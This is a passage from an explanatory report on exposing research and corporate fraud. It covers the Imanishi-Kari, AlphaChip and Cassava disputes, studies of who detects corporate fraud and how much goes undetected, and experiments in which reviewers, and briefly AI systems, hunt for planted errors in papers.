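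Walter Stewart and Ned Feder, two NIH scientists who investigated fraud on their own initiative, took the case to Congressman John Dingell, whose committee oversaw the NIH's budget. Dingell held hearings and had the Secret Service, whose document examiners usually study forged currency and identity papers, examine the laboratory notebooks. In 1994 the Office of Research Integrity found Imanishi-Kari guilty of 19 charges of misconduct and proposed barring her from federal research funding for ten years. The office relied on statistics, the Secret Service's findings and scientific evidence, according to the Public Health Service's *ORI Finds Researcher Guilty of Misconduct* (1994).

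The accusation damaged two careers long before it was tested at a hearing. Baltimore, who had not been accused of misconduct, resigned under pressure as president of Rockefeller University, and Tufts University demoted Imanishi-Kari from assistant professor to research assistant, according to MIT News' *Imanishi-Kari case ends, but debate on scientific conduct continues*. She could not cross-examine the witnesses against her until June 1995, nine years after O'Toole read the notebook. A year later the appeals panel, made up of two board members and an independent virologist, rejected every charge.

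### Why the forensic evidence did not stand

The Office of Research Integrity had conceded that the disputed data, if they existed, were enough to support the paper. The case therefore depended on whether one of Imanishi-Kari's notebooks was authentic. Her laboratory measured radioactivity with counters that printed their results on paper tape, and she pasted the tapes onto notebook pages. The Secret Service accepted that the tapes came from such machines but tried to show that they were older than the dates beside them.

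Some tapes on pages dated 1985 had a greenish tint, and the examiners found no green tape dated after January 1984 in any other researcher's notebook. That would be strong evidence if they had seen nearly every tape from 1985, but they had only the roughly 60 notebooks still at MIT years later. Students usually took their notebooks when they left, and many researchers threw tapes away after copying the numbers. Suppose other people in the building printed five green tapes in 1985, and each had a one-in-five chance of surviving in a notebook the examiners saw. The examiners would have found none of them about a third of the time.

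The examiners also matched the green tapes to tapes from 1981 to 1984 by typeface and ink. But two of the printers had nearly identical typefaces, staff swapped printers when one broke down, and hundreds of thousands of ribbons might have contained the same ink. The ink test could show that two tapes came from different ribbons but not that they came from the same one.

The most damaging finding was that some pages dated 1984 carried indentations from writing on pages dated 1986 that had lain on top of them. The examiners inferred that Imanishi-Kari had written the "1984" pages in 1986, after the paper came out. The panel accepted that she might have, but she had never claimed otherwise. She kept her tapes loose in folders, arranged them on pages months or years later, and estimated the dates of the experiments. She assembled the notebook only in 1988, on a lawyer's advice, so that the NIH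 could read it. The examiners had assumed that it was a running diary, apparently because another of her lawyers had confirmed that the notebooks were "contemporaneous" with the experiments, although he had also explained at length what he meant by the word.

The examiners argued that the results converged, though they agreed that no single test proved anything. Weak clues can add up if they are independent. If fraud and honesty seem equally likely at first, three independent clues that are each twice as likely under fraud than under honesty raise the probability of fraud to eight in nine. Here, though, one innocent habit, writing up old results late, could explain the paper, the pen ink and the indentations, so evidence of that habit would weaken all three clues.

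The statistical evidence failed for a similar reason. The Office of Research Integrity compared the suspect numbers with what it expected from random variation and from unquestioned data. The office did not establish that the experiments met the conditions for such randomness, or that the two sets of data were comparable. One of its two statisticians testified that he would not infer fabrication from the statistics alone.

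The panel also asked why anyone would have invented these particular numbers. Most of the disputed data never appeared in the paper, and many of the disputed results were conflicting or bizarre, which would only attract questions. Walter Gilbert, a Nobel laureate who testified for the Office of Research Integrity, said that people who fake experiments usually produce data that are too accurate. But after the ruling, Gilbert told the *New York Times* that the Secret Service's evidence still persuaded him.

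The panel decided that the charges were not proven, but acknowledged that no hearing can completely rule out improper conduct. It also described the paper as "rife with errors of all sorts" and blamed all the authors for them. O'Toole was therefore right that the paper had faults, and her complaint led to published corrections, but the larger charge of deliberate fabrication failed. Goodman writes in *Multiple Investigations* that Tufts made Imanishi-Kari an associate professor after the ruling.

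### Google's chip layouts

In 2021 Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie reported in *Nature* that their software could arrange the large blocks of a computer chip, such as its memory, in hours and at least as well as human engineers. Good arrangements keep the wires between blocks short and uncrowded. The software used reinforcement learning, trying many layouts and receiving a higher score for better ones. The researchers first trained it on earlier chips, a step called pre-training. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaChip (controversy)*, the paper used twenty earlier designs for this and reported results on five blocks. The blocks were parts of Google's own AI chips, so outsiders could not repeat the tests on them.

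Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager at Google, was responsible for evaluating the project, according to Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer's Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). He and several colleagues wrote a paper disputing the findings. Engadget's *Google fires another AI researcher who reportedly challenged findings*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that a company committee rejected the paper, and that Google dismissed Chatterjee in March 2022 when the group hoped to take the matter to the chief executive and the board. Google told the *Times* that it had terminated him "with cause" but did not give the cause.

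In *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial*, Chatterjee (2023) claims that Google wrongfully terminated him and broke California's whistleblower law. In July 2023 a judge tentatively refused to throw out the case. At that stage a judge asks whether the allegations would break the law if they were true, so the ruling did not establish why Google fired him.

The scientific dispute doesn't depend on the lawsuit. At the University of California, San Diego, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tested Google's published code against other methods, including simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that changes a layout at random and keeps the improvements, but early on also accepts some worse layouts to avoid getting stuck. Google's method generally did worse than both annealing and a commercial tool. Andrew Kahng had initially supported the Google paper, writing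 an admiring commentary on it for *Nature* in 2021.

In September 2023 *Nature* warned readers that it was looking into doubts about the paper, and withdrew Kahng's commentary. Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) quotes Goldie and Mirhoseini's reply that Google had used the method for several generations of its AI chips and that the chips had been manufactured. That is good evidence that the layouts work, but it doesn't show that they were better than those another tool would have produced for the same blocks, which was the claim in dispute.

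Their objections to the San Diego tests were stronger. In a full rebuttal published later, reported in Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*, Google DeepMind argued that the critics had skipped pre-training, used much less computing power than the original study, stopped the training too early, and tested on older kinds of chip. Skipping pre-training makes for an unfair test of a method that learns from experience. But Google's pre-training designs were secret, so the critics could not have repeated that step as the original paper described it.

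The San Diego team then revised its study as *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. The revision added modern chips of the kind Google had asked for, a stronger version of annealing and Google's latest code, and studied Google's new advice on pre-training. The team also used commercial software to measure the power, speed and area of the wired layouts, because the score that Google's software learns from is only a quick approximation of these. The team says that nobody outside Google has yet confirmed how well the method handles larger designs or how much pre-training helps.

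*Nature* has not retracted the paper. According to an editing request on Wikipedia's *Talk:Google Brain*, the journal finished its investigation and published an addendum in September 2024 "upholding AlphaChip's claims". The team behind the original paper wrote that addendum, so it is not independent confirmation. Outsiders have not been able to reproduce the claim. Google could largely settle the question by letting a neutral team run rival tools on the five original blocks.

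### Cassava and the short sellers

Cassava Sciences, a small Texan company, was developing an Alzheimer's drug called simufilam. Much of the laboratory research behind it came from Hoau-Yan Wang, a medical professor at the City University of New York and a paid adviser to the company. In 2021 doctors who had sold Cassava's shares short publicly petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to halt the drug's trials, alleging that somebody had manipulated the data. Four other scientists, also short sellers, published similar charges on social media and on cassavafraud.com.

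The FDA denied the petition in early 2022, saying that a petition was not the right way to request an investigation. It took no position on the data. According to Compliance Week's *All Cassava Sciences articles*, one of the magazine's reports argued that the petition showed how much short sellers can hurt a company through this process "regardless of innocence or guilt".

Cassava sued the four scientists for defamation that year. As in Gino's suit against the Data Colada bloggers, the judge dismissed much of the case. Cassava sued again but dropped the suit after a grand jury indicted Wang in June 2024, according to Reuters reporter Cohen. The indictment accused Wang of defrauding the NIH by using false data in grant applications. Cassava Sciences (2024) said the grants to Wang and the company totaled about $16 million. Lawyers quoted in Retraction Watch's *'Rare' criminal charges for data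 manipulation in Cassava case* (2024) said prosecutors seldom bring such charges over research data.

In October 2025, after jury selection, the Justice Department dropped its case against Wang, a Cassava advisor, "in the interests of justice", according to Compliance Week's *DOJ dismisses indictment against Cassava advisor amid legal flaws*. The dismissal was with prejudice, so the department cannot bring the same charges again. Wang's lawyers at Dykema (2025) called it a "complete vindication" and blamed "profit-seeking short sellers" for the allegations. In February 2026, Cassava said the department had also ended its investigation of the company, according to Reuters.

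In a separate case, the SEC alleged that Cassava told investors in September 2020 that patients' cognition had significantly improved, without disclosing that the full data showed "no measurable cognitive improvement" in one kind of memory (Asianet Newsable, *Cassava Sciences Says DOJ Has Closed Probe Into Allegations*). Cassava and two former executives agreed to pay more than $40 million, and the SEC also charged Wang with manipulating the trial results (SEC (2024)). Cassava settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to court records that NYU Law lists.

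Simufilam then failed in two large trials against a placebo. Cassava stopped developing it for Alzheimer's in 2025 and is now trying it for a rare form of epilepsy.

The short sellers were right to doubt the drug, and the SEC's case supports their view that investors were misled. Nobody has proved in court that Wang fabricated data, but the dismissal of the indictment doesn't show that the data were sound. The failed trials can't prove fabrication, because most Alzheimer's drugs fail, including those based on honest research.

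As with Markopolos, the short sellers' financial interest was a reason to check their claims, not to dismiss them. Cassava and Wang, whom it paid, had money at stake too. How much a short position should worry readers depends on when the critic closes it. A short seller who sells borrowed shares at $100, publishes an accusation, and buys the shares back the next day at $70 makes $30 a share whether or not the accusation is true. One who waits for the trial results makes money only if the drug disappoints. So knowing when critics plan to close their positions is more useful than knowing only that they hold them. One case cannot show how often short sellers are right overall.

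### When a good test mostly flags sound work

Even a careful and disinterested critic will accuse innocent people if faults are rare. Suppose 40 of 1,000 papers are faulty, close to the share of biology papers with problematic images in one large survey. Suppose also that a screening test catches 90% of the faulty papers and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

| | Faulty | Sound | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
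| Flagged | 36 | 48 | 84 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 912 | 916 |
| All papers | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The test classifies most papers correctly, but 48 of the 84 it flags (57%) are sound, so a critic who published all 84 names would accuse more people wrongly than correctly.

A second test with the same accuracy would help greatly if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Applied to the 84 flagged papers, it would flag about 32 of the faulty ones again and only two or three of the sound ones, so about 93% of the remaining accusations would be correct. If both tests made the same mistakes, however, the second would clear none of the sound papers. Comparing an image with the laboratory's original file is a much more independent check than running another program on the published picture.

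The share of papers that are faulty to begin with matters as much as the test. If a colleague's tip leads the critic to a laboratory where 40% of the papers are faulty, the same screen would be right about 92% of the time. This is one reason a warning from an insider is more useful than a wide search, provided the insider has seen something and is not just repeating a rumour.

In its 1994 financial year, the Office of Research Integrity closed 52 major cases and found misconduct in 14 of them, or 27%. The Scientist's *Scientists Exonerated By ORI Report Lingering Wounds* reported that about 70% of the cases reaching the office ended with the accused cleared. The office also cleared people who had made honest errors and people whose guilt it could not prove, so not all of these accusations were false.

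### What an accuser owes the accused

Accusations of misconduct can harm researchers even when they are cleared. The Office of Research Integrity's *ORI Newsletter* (1996) describes a survey of 108 researchers whose cases had ended without a misconduct finding. Of the 54 who replied, 60% reported at least one bad consequence, such as ostracism, delayed grants or a threatened lawsuit, and 17% had lost a job, a promotion or a pay rise. Most said the overall effect on their careers was neutral, and 94% were still doing research, though that figure may be too high because those who had left science may have been harder to reach.

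An accuser can prevent some of this harm by asking how the accused made the records before deciding what they mean. The Secret Service examiners avoided learning about the science so that it would not bias them. That was sensible while they were measuring ink and paper, but they then drew conclusions about honesty without interviewing the people who had made the notebooks. They could have recorded their measurements first and then asked for explanations. Imanishi-Kari had also offered to let anyone with doubts repeat the experiments in her laboratory, and as far as the panel knew, nobody accepted.

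Critics should also claim no more than their evidence supports. Baggerly and Coombes reported errors in the Duke predictors without alleging misconduct, so their criticism would have been sound even if every error had been an accident. Critics who test a product or method should try to run it as its maker intended and say where they couldn't, as the dispute over Google's chips shows. They should publish their data and disclose any financial interest when they make the accusation.

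Giving the accused a chance to reply also gives a dishonest person time to destroy records, and Theranos used its time to threaten the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources. An outsider can save copies of the published files before making contact, and a university can secure the laboratory's records first, as the federal misconduct rule requires. The accused should get a reasonable deadline to reply, kept short if patients are in danger, but no power to stop publication.

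Accusers who turn out to be wrong should say so as publicly as they made the charge, because the institution may not correct the record. In the 1996 survey, 30 institutions had done nothing to restore the reputations of researchers they had cleared.

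## Who detects fraud, and how much goes undetected

Researchers have tried to measure which kinds of critic expose the most fraud and how much fraud is never exposed, since case histories can't show either. They have collected every known case of one type, questioned investigators, and searched for faults in samples that weren't chosen on suspicion.

### The first to expose 216 alleged frauds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from 2,171 lawsuits in which shareholders accused companies of misleading them. Law firms file such suits almost automatically when a share price drops sharply, so few serious frauds at large companies would escape one, but many of the suits are weak. The economists kept only suits against US companies with at least $750 million in assets,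 which left 501. They then removed dismissed cases, cases settled for less than $3 million, and several other kinds of doubtful or unrelated claims.

That left 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. The companies almost always settled without admitting wrongdoing, so some of the cases may have involved gross negligence or mistakes rather than fraud.

The economists read about 800 news articles per case to find who had started the events that exposed the fraud. That was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. They credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous for it. They credited journalists only if the article cited no source for its information, not even an anonymous one.

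A research assistant and at least one of the economists classified each case separately, and the economists classified them all again a year later. On average, the share price fell by about 20% in the two days around the date they chose, which suggests that they usually identified when investors learned something new. But they could not detect employees who secretly tipped off reporters, so their count probably understates the role of employees.

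In 64 of the 216 cases, the company revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table shows who first revealed it in the other 152. The last column gives more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements.

| Who exposed it first | Cases | Share | Share weighted by penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
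| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and government agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

The SEC and the auditors, who are supposed to protect investors, together exposed 26 frauds, the same number as employees. Industry regulators, such as the agencies that oversee drugs or aviation, exposed another 20, bringing the total for formal overseers to 46, or 30%. Journalists mattered most in the largest cases, probably because a scoop about a famous company does more for a reporter's career.

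The percentages depend on which cases are included. Employees exposed 17% of the 152 cases in the table but only 12% of all 216. Companies reveal their own problems more often in other samples, and were the source 71% of the time in one set of SEC enforcement cases, which involve mostly smaller firms. The percentages also depend on how cases are classified. A 2007 working paper with the same title credited employees with exposing 19% of cases and auditors with 14%.

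### Access to information and rewards

Employees often come across evidence of fraud at work, while short sellers and lawyers have to search for it. Dyck and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing the ten types of detector in the table. Only employees and auditors got most of their information from inside the company. The economists estimated that a detector without inside access was 15 percentage points less likely to expose a given fraud, after allowing for what each type stood to gain.

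The raw gap is much smaller. Employees and auditors each exposed about 14% of the cases on average, and the other eight types about 9% each. The larger figure therefore depends on the economists' judgement of who had a motive. For example, they counted journalists as having a career incentive, but employees as having a financial one only in healthcare. The effect also disappeared when they weighted cases by penalties. They concluded that how hard it is to find information matters less when the fraud is very large.

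They compared healthcare with other industries because the government pays a large part of US medical bills, which gives healthcare employees more chances to earn a reward through a *qui tam* suit. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. The difference is statistically significant, but it probably rests on only about 20 healthcare cases.

Healthcare workers might report more for reasons other than money. The economists tested whether employees come forward more often in regulated industries generally, and whether healthcare companies have fewer layers of management, which would let more staff see what executives do. Neither explained the gap. The economists also found no sign that rewards had encouraged baseless claims, since a smaller share of shareholder suits was dismissed or settled for small sums in healthcare than elsewhere. That evidence is only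 indirect, because a baseless *qui tam* claim need not lead to a shareholder suit.

### Short sellers who stay anonymous

Short sellers have a strong reason to spread bad news, but also a reason to do it secretly, because companies may sue them or cut them off from information. News reports identified a short seller as the first detector in only five of the 216 cases. To find cases where short sellers had stayed hidden, Dyck and colleagues compared the average number of shares sold short in the three months before each exposure with the number in the year before. They credited short sellers if the average had risen by more than three standard deviations.

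Crediting short sellers with frauds where short selling had jumped added 17 cases to their total. The economists had originally credited ten of these to the company itself, three to analysts, two to the media and two to clients or competitors. Most of the short sellers' 14.5% share therefore comes from trading patterns. A jump in short selling shows that some investors expected bad news, but not that they exposed it. They may have been acting on a rumour from an employee, who would deserve the credit.

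Other research suggests that short sellers do notice fraud early. Karpoff and Lou (2010), in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, found that short selling rose steadily in the 19 months before the public learned that a company had misstated its accounts. Companies with more short selling were also caught sooner. Short sellers might have sped up discovery, or they might have chosen companies whose fraud was already easiest to see.

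### Tips in the workplace

Employers usually want to know when their employees steal from them. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, surveys its members about such cases every two years. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of them, internal audits 15% and management reviews 13%. Tips have been the most common way of detecting fraud in every edition since 1996.

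Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Employees' tips uncovered roughly a quarter of all the cases. Whistleblowers who did not use a formal channel most often told their direct supervisor. Telling a supervisor is reasonable if a colleague is stealing, but it may achieve little if senior managers are misleading shareholders, as in the lawsuits that Dyck and colleagues studied.

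The survey does not represent all workplace fraud. Each examiner described only the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, so small thefts are underrepresented. Examiners counted equally whether they had handled one case or 30. The survey also included only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible. This may overstate how often tips uncover fraud, because a tip often names a suspect while an unexplained gap in the accounts does not. Only 2,402 of the 10,276 responses were usable.

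The share of cases found through tips also depends on what else an organisation does to find fraud. In the United States and Canada, tips uncovered 36% of cases and management reviews 17%. In Latin America and the Caribbean, the figures were 54% and 9%. A high share may mean that employees are unusually willing to report or that managers are not checking.

### Estimating the frauds that nobody found

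All these figures cover only detected frauds. To estimate the rest, researchers need a group of companies that came under much closer scrutiny than usual for a reason unrelated to their own conduct. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the former clients of Arthur Andersen, which had audited Enron and about a fifth of large US listed companies.

Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, and its clients had to find new auditors. The new firms had good reason to look hard for problems they might be blamed for missing. Journalists, short sellers and the companies' own directors were also suspicious of anything Andersen had approved. Companies could not have prepared for this scrutiny, because nobody expected Andersen to fail.

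Suppose fraud is equally common in two groups of 1,000 companies. Ordinary checks expose 20 frauds in one group, and a search that finds everything exposes 60 in the other. The first group must have about 60 frauds too, so ordinary checks catch about a third of them.

In general, the share of companies exposed for fraud is the share committing it multiplied by the chance that a fraud is caught. If *F* means that a company is committing fraud, *A* that it was an Andersen client and *O* that it had another auditor, then:

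P(*F* and caught, given *O*) = P(*F*, given *O*) × P(caught, given *F* and *O*)

P(*F* and caught, given *A*) = P(*F*, given *A*) × P(caught, given *F* and *A*)

Researchers can observe only the left-hand sides. The economists made two assumptions to get further. One is that fraud was equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies, so that P(*F*, given *O*) equals P(*F*, given *A*). The other is that the extra scrutiny caught every fraud at Andersen's former clients, so that P(caught, given *F* and *A*) is 1. Dividing the top equation by the bottom one then gives the detection rate in normal conditions:

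P(caught, given *F* and *O*) = P(*F* and caught, given *O*) ÷ P(*F* and caught, given *A*)

They counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, using four measures of misconduct. The numbers of companies in the table are calculated from the totals and ratios they published.

| Type of misconduct | 353 former Andersen clients | 2,404 other companies | Detection rate |
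|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud revealed through auditors | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud alleged in shareholder suits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

The economists based their best estimate on the top two rows, because a new auditor is much more likely to find an accounting problem than, say, a price-fixing deal. Combining those rows gives a detection rate of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which means about two in three frauds go undetected.

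They then used this rate to estimate how common fraud is. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing 3.4% by the detection rate of 0.33 gives an estimate of about 10% of large companies committing fraud, with a range from 7% to 14%. Using the rate for shareholder suits, 0.47, would give 7%.

### How far to trust the one-in-three figure

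Corrected accounts provide 168 of the 189 cases behind the best estimate, but a correction can follow from an honest misreading of accounting rules. A new auditor may also demand a correction that another auditor would not, because it is nervous or wants to blame its predecessor. The detection rate for actual securities fraud revealed through auditors is similar, but it is based on only 21 cases.

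The most important assumption is that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were more dishonest, the estimate of hidden fraud would be too high. If fraud had been one and a half times as common among them, for example, the true detection rate would be about 0.5. Before Andersen's collapse, its clients had been caught about as often as other companies, but this proves little, since a lenient auditor could have had more dishonest clients and caught fewer of them. Two formulas that use a company's published accounts to estimate how likely it is to be manipulating them provide better evidence, because they do not depend on anyone having been caught. They gave no sign that Andersen's clients were more likely to be manipulating their accounts.

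Andersen also had more clients in some industries than others, so the economists repeated the calculation, leaving out one industry at a time, and reported little change. However, excluding communications and transport raised the detection rate for securities fraud revealed through auditors from 0.29 to 0.59, while the rate for corrected accounts barely changed.

The 10% estimate would be too low if the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients missed some frauds. If it caught only 80% of them, the normal detection rate would be about 0.26, and about 13% of large companies would be committing fraud in an average year. The economists therefore call 10% a lower bound, though it is one only if Andersen's clients were typical.

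The ratio counts a fraud at another auditor's client as undetected if it came to light after the two-year window, such as in 2005. If the scrutiny had only led to earlier discoveries, Andersen's former clients should have had fewer exposures than other companies between 2004 and 2006. Dyck and colleagues found no significant difference, which suggests many of the extra frauds would otherwise have stayed hidden, at least for several years.

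Other methods give higher figures, though they often measure something broader than securities fraud. In a survey that the economists cite, 169 chief financial officers estimated that 18% of companies manage their earnings to misrepresent performance. One statistical model implies that 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts and that only 6% of the manipulation is detected. The estimates differ mainly in how serious a distortion must be to count.

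### Screening research papers

Researchers can measure faulty science more directly by checking a large sample of published papers without waiting for a complaint. Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, examined the images in 20,621 papers published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014. They looked for the same picture presented as the result of different experiments, including shifted, rotated or altered copies.

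They found problematic images in 3.8% of the papers, or nearly 800. At least half of these, or about 2% of all the papers, showed signs of deliberate manipulation, such as alterations that are hard to make by accident. Other papers by the same authors were more likely than average to have problems, which supports checking a researcher's other work after finding a problem in one paper.

The 3.8% is a share of published papers, not of scientists, and it covers only one kind of fault. Someone inspecting a paper's images cannot spot an invented table of numbers, a photograph that shows the wrong experiment but appears only once, or an image copied from another paper. This method would have missed the problems in both the Duke predictors and Gino's spreadsheets.

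Newer studies use software to screen far more papers for signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated or low-quality papers to researchers who need publications. Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly*, estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill papers doubles every year and a half, while the total number of papers doubles about every 15 years. Part of the growth in suspected papers could be due to critics getting better at spotting them.

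Scancar and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of retracted paper-mill articles. The model flagged nearly 10% of about 2.6 million cancer papers as similarly worded. A flag is much weaker evidence of fraud than a duplicated image, since honest authors also use stock phrases. If such a screen caught 90% of paper-mill articles and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine ones, a flagged share of 10% would mean that only about 6% of the papers screened came from paper mills.

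### Who would have found it otherwise

The counts of first detectors do not measure what would have happened without them. For example, employees might expose 40 of 100 frauds and journalists 13. If auditors would have found all 40 of the employees' cases a few months later, but nobody else would ever have found the journalists' 13, then the journalists did more to reduce the number of undetected frauds, even though the employees exposed about three times as many.

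Exposures often have several causes. Inspectors were already due at Theranos's laboratory when Erika Cheung wrote to them, so they might have found the faults without her letter, though perhaps later or after a less thorough search. An employee's rumour may also prompt a short seller to investigate, and the short seller's questions may lead a journalist to the story, but the count includes only one of them as the detector.

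A group's share of exposures can fall even if it exposes as many frauds as before, because the shares must add up to 100%. In the study of 216 companies, auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules for them, while employees' share fell from 18% to 13%. Employees may not have become much less active, since their share would have fallen to about 15% if auditors had exposed more frauds and every other group had exposed exactly as many as before. The auditors' increase shows that a group's share depends partly on its legal duties and risks, so a low share does not prove that the group is unable to detect fraud.

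A better test is to see what changes when one kind of critic disappears. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) compared violations and penalties at listed companies' local plants and offices before and after a nearby newspaper closed. Recorded violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. Economic decline could both close a newspaper and lead companies to cut corners, but the researchers report that local conditions did not explain the increase.

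Regulators penalised these violations, so they were still catching companies after the newspapers had gone. The increase most likely happened because managers took more risks once no local reporter was watching. If so, the newspapers had been preventing violations as well as exposing them, and counts of who detected violations leave out the ones they prevented.

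## Experiments on finding faults and reporting them

Regulators can also prevent harm by stopping a dangerous product before it goes on sale. The best-known American example is Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who joined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1960 and kept thalidomide off the US market. Unlike Baggerly, Markopolos or Cheung, she had the power to refuse approval.

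### Kelsey and the missing evidence

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to the U.S. Food and Drug Administration to sell thalidomide, a German sedative that doctors in about two dozen countries already prescribed, often for morning sickness. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports that it was only the second application Kelsey had reviewed at the agency, and that her supervisors gave it to her because they thought there would be "no problems with sleeping pills".

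A chemist, a pharmacologist and Kelsey, the medical officer, examined the application. The drug would be approved automatically if nobody objected within 60 days, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. Kelsey found too few clinical reports, and Smithsonian Magazine describes most of them as doctors' testimonials rather than sound studies.

Accounts differ on what Kelsey had to prove to refuse thalidomide. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* states that she could deny the application only by proving the drug unsafe. The FDA's history states that manufacturers legally had to provide evidence of safety before a sale, and that she refused because the evidence was inadequate. The FDA's version fits what she did. The rule was weakened by a 60-day limit, after which a drug was approved if the reviewer had done nothing, but an objection did not have to show harm. Kelsey could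 tell Merrell that its application was incomplete, and each new submission started another 60 days.

Merrell had five tons of thalidomide in American warehouses, according to Warsh (2018). UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* recounts that one of the company's executives pressed Kelsey with phone calls, letters and visits. In December 1960 a British medical journal published reports of painful nerve inflammation in people who took the drug. Kelsey asked Merrell for more evidence, including evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, because a drug that damaged an adult's nerves might also harm a fetus. In November 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe limb defects in babies, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

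Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market without discovering the birth defects it caused. She could do this because nobody had shown thalidomide to be safe and the company carried the burden of proof. If she had needed proof of harm, the drug could have gone on sale about a year before that proof appeared. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to show that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

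The story of one woman against a company omits that Kelsey worked in a team that applied new professional standards, as Warsh notes. Merrell had also given the drug to American doctors for testing, so the refusal did not protect every American baby. A reviewer who asked every company for more evidence would have stopped thalidomide too, but would have delayed many useful drugs. One refusal therefore can't show how well reviewers tell bad evidence from good. Experimenters can measure this by planting faults in known places.

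### How many planted errors reviewers find

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of the weaknesses on average. None found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*.

The experiment also tested two popular reforms, hiding the authors' names from some reviewers and requiring some to sign their reports. The group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1, and the differences were not statistically significant. One group believed it was reviewing an ordinary submission and did no better or worse, so the artificial setting probably does not explain the low scores.

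*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) tested whether training improves peer review. The researchers planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three reports of clinical trials and sent them to reviewers for *The BMJ*, about 600 of whom had agreed to take part. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) later reported that, before any training, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors.

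Some reviewers then attended a training day, others received a package to study at home, and a third group got no training. On the second paper, two to three months later, the untrained reviewers found an average of 2.13 major errors, compared with 2.96 for those who attended the training day and 3.14 for those who received the package. On the third paper, about six months after that, the gap had narrowed and was no longer significant. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* searched for every trial up to April 2022 and found only one that measured error detection. In that trial, trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7.

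Reviewers are better at judging papers than these averages suggest. A reviewer who has found three serious faults has reason enough to reject a paper and may stop looking. Depending on the group, 76% to 92% of reviewers recommended rejecting the second paper, though about a quarter of the untrained reviewers would have let it through. The error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a method of assigning patients to treatments that does not leave the choice to chance. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

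Journals usually ask two or three people to review a paper, which helps less than one might expect. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of catching each of nine errors, each will find 2.7 on average. If their misses are unrelated, three reviewers will together find about 5.9. If instead three of the errors are easy, so that 80% of reviewers catch each one, and only 5% catch each of the other six, each reviewer will still find 2.7 on average, but three together will find only about 3.8.

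Reviewers' expectations also affect what they find. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each read one of two versions of a paper. The versions differed only in whether the treatment appeared to work. Reviewers found more errors in the version with no effect and scored the methods higher in the other, although the methods were identical. Similarly, a published letter had made the reviewers of Perez's Duke paper wary.

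### AI systems as error finders

Computer scientists now run similar tests on AI systems. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early test in which language models found the planted error in 7 of 13 computer science papers.

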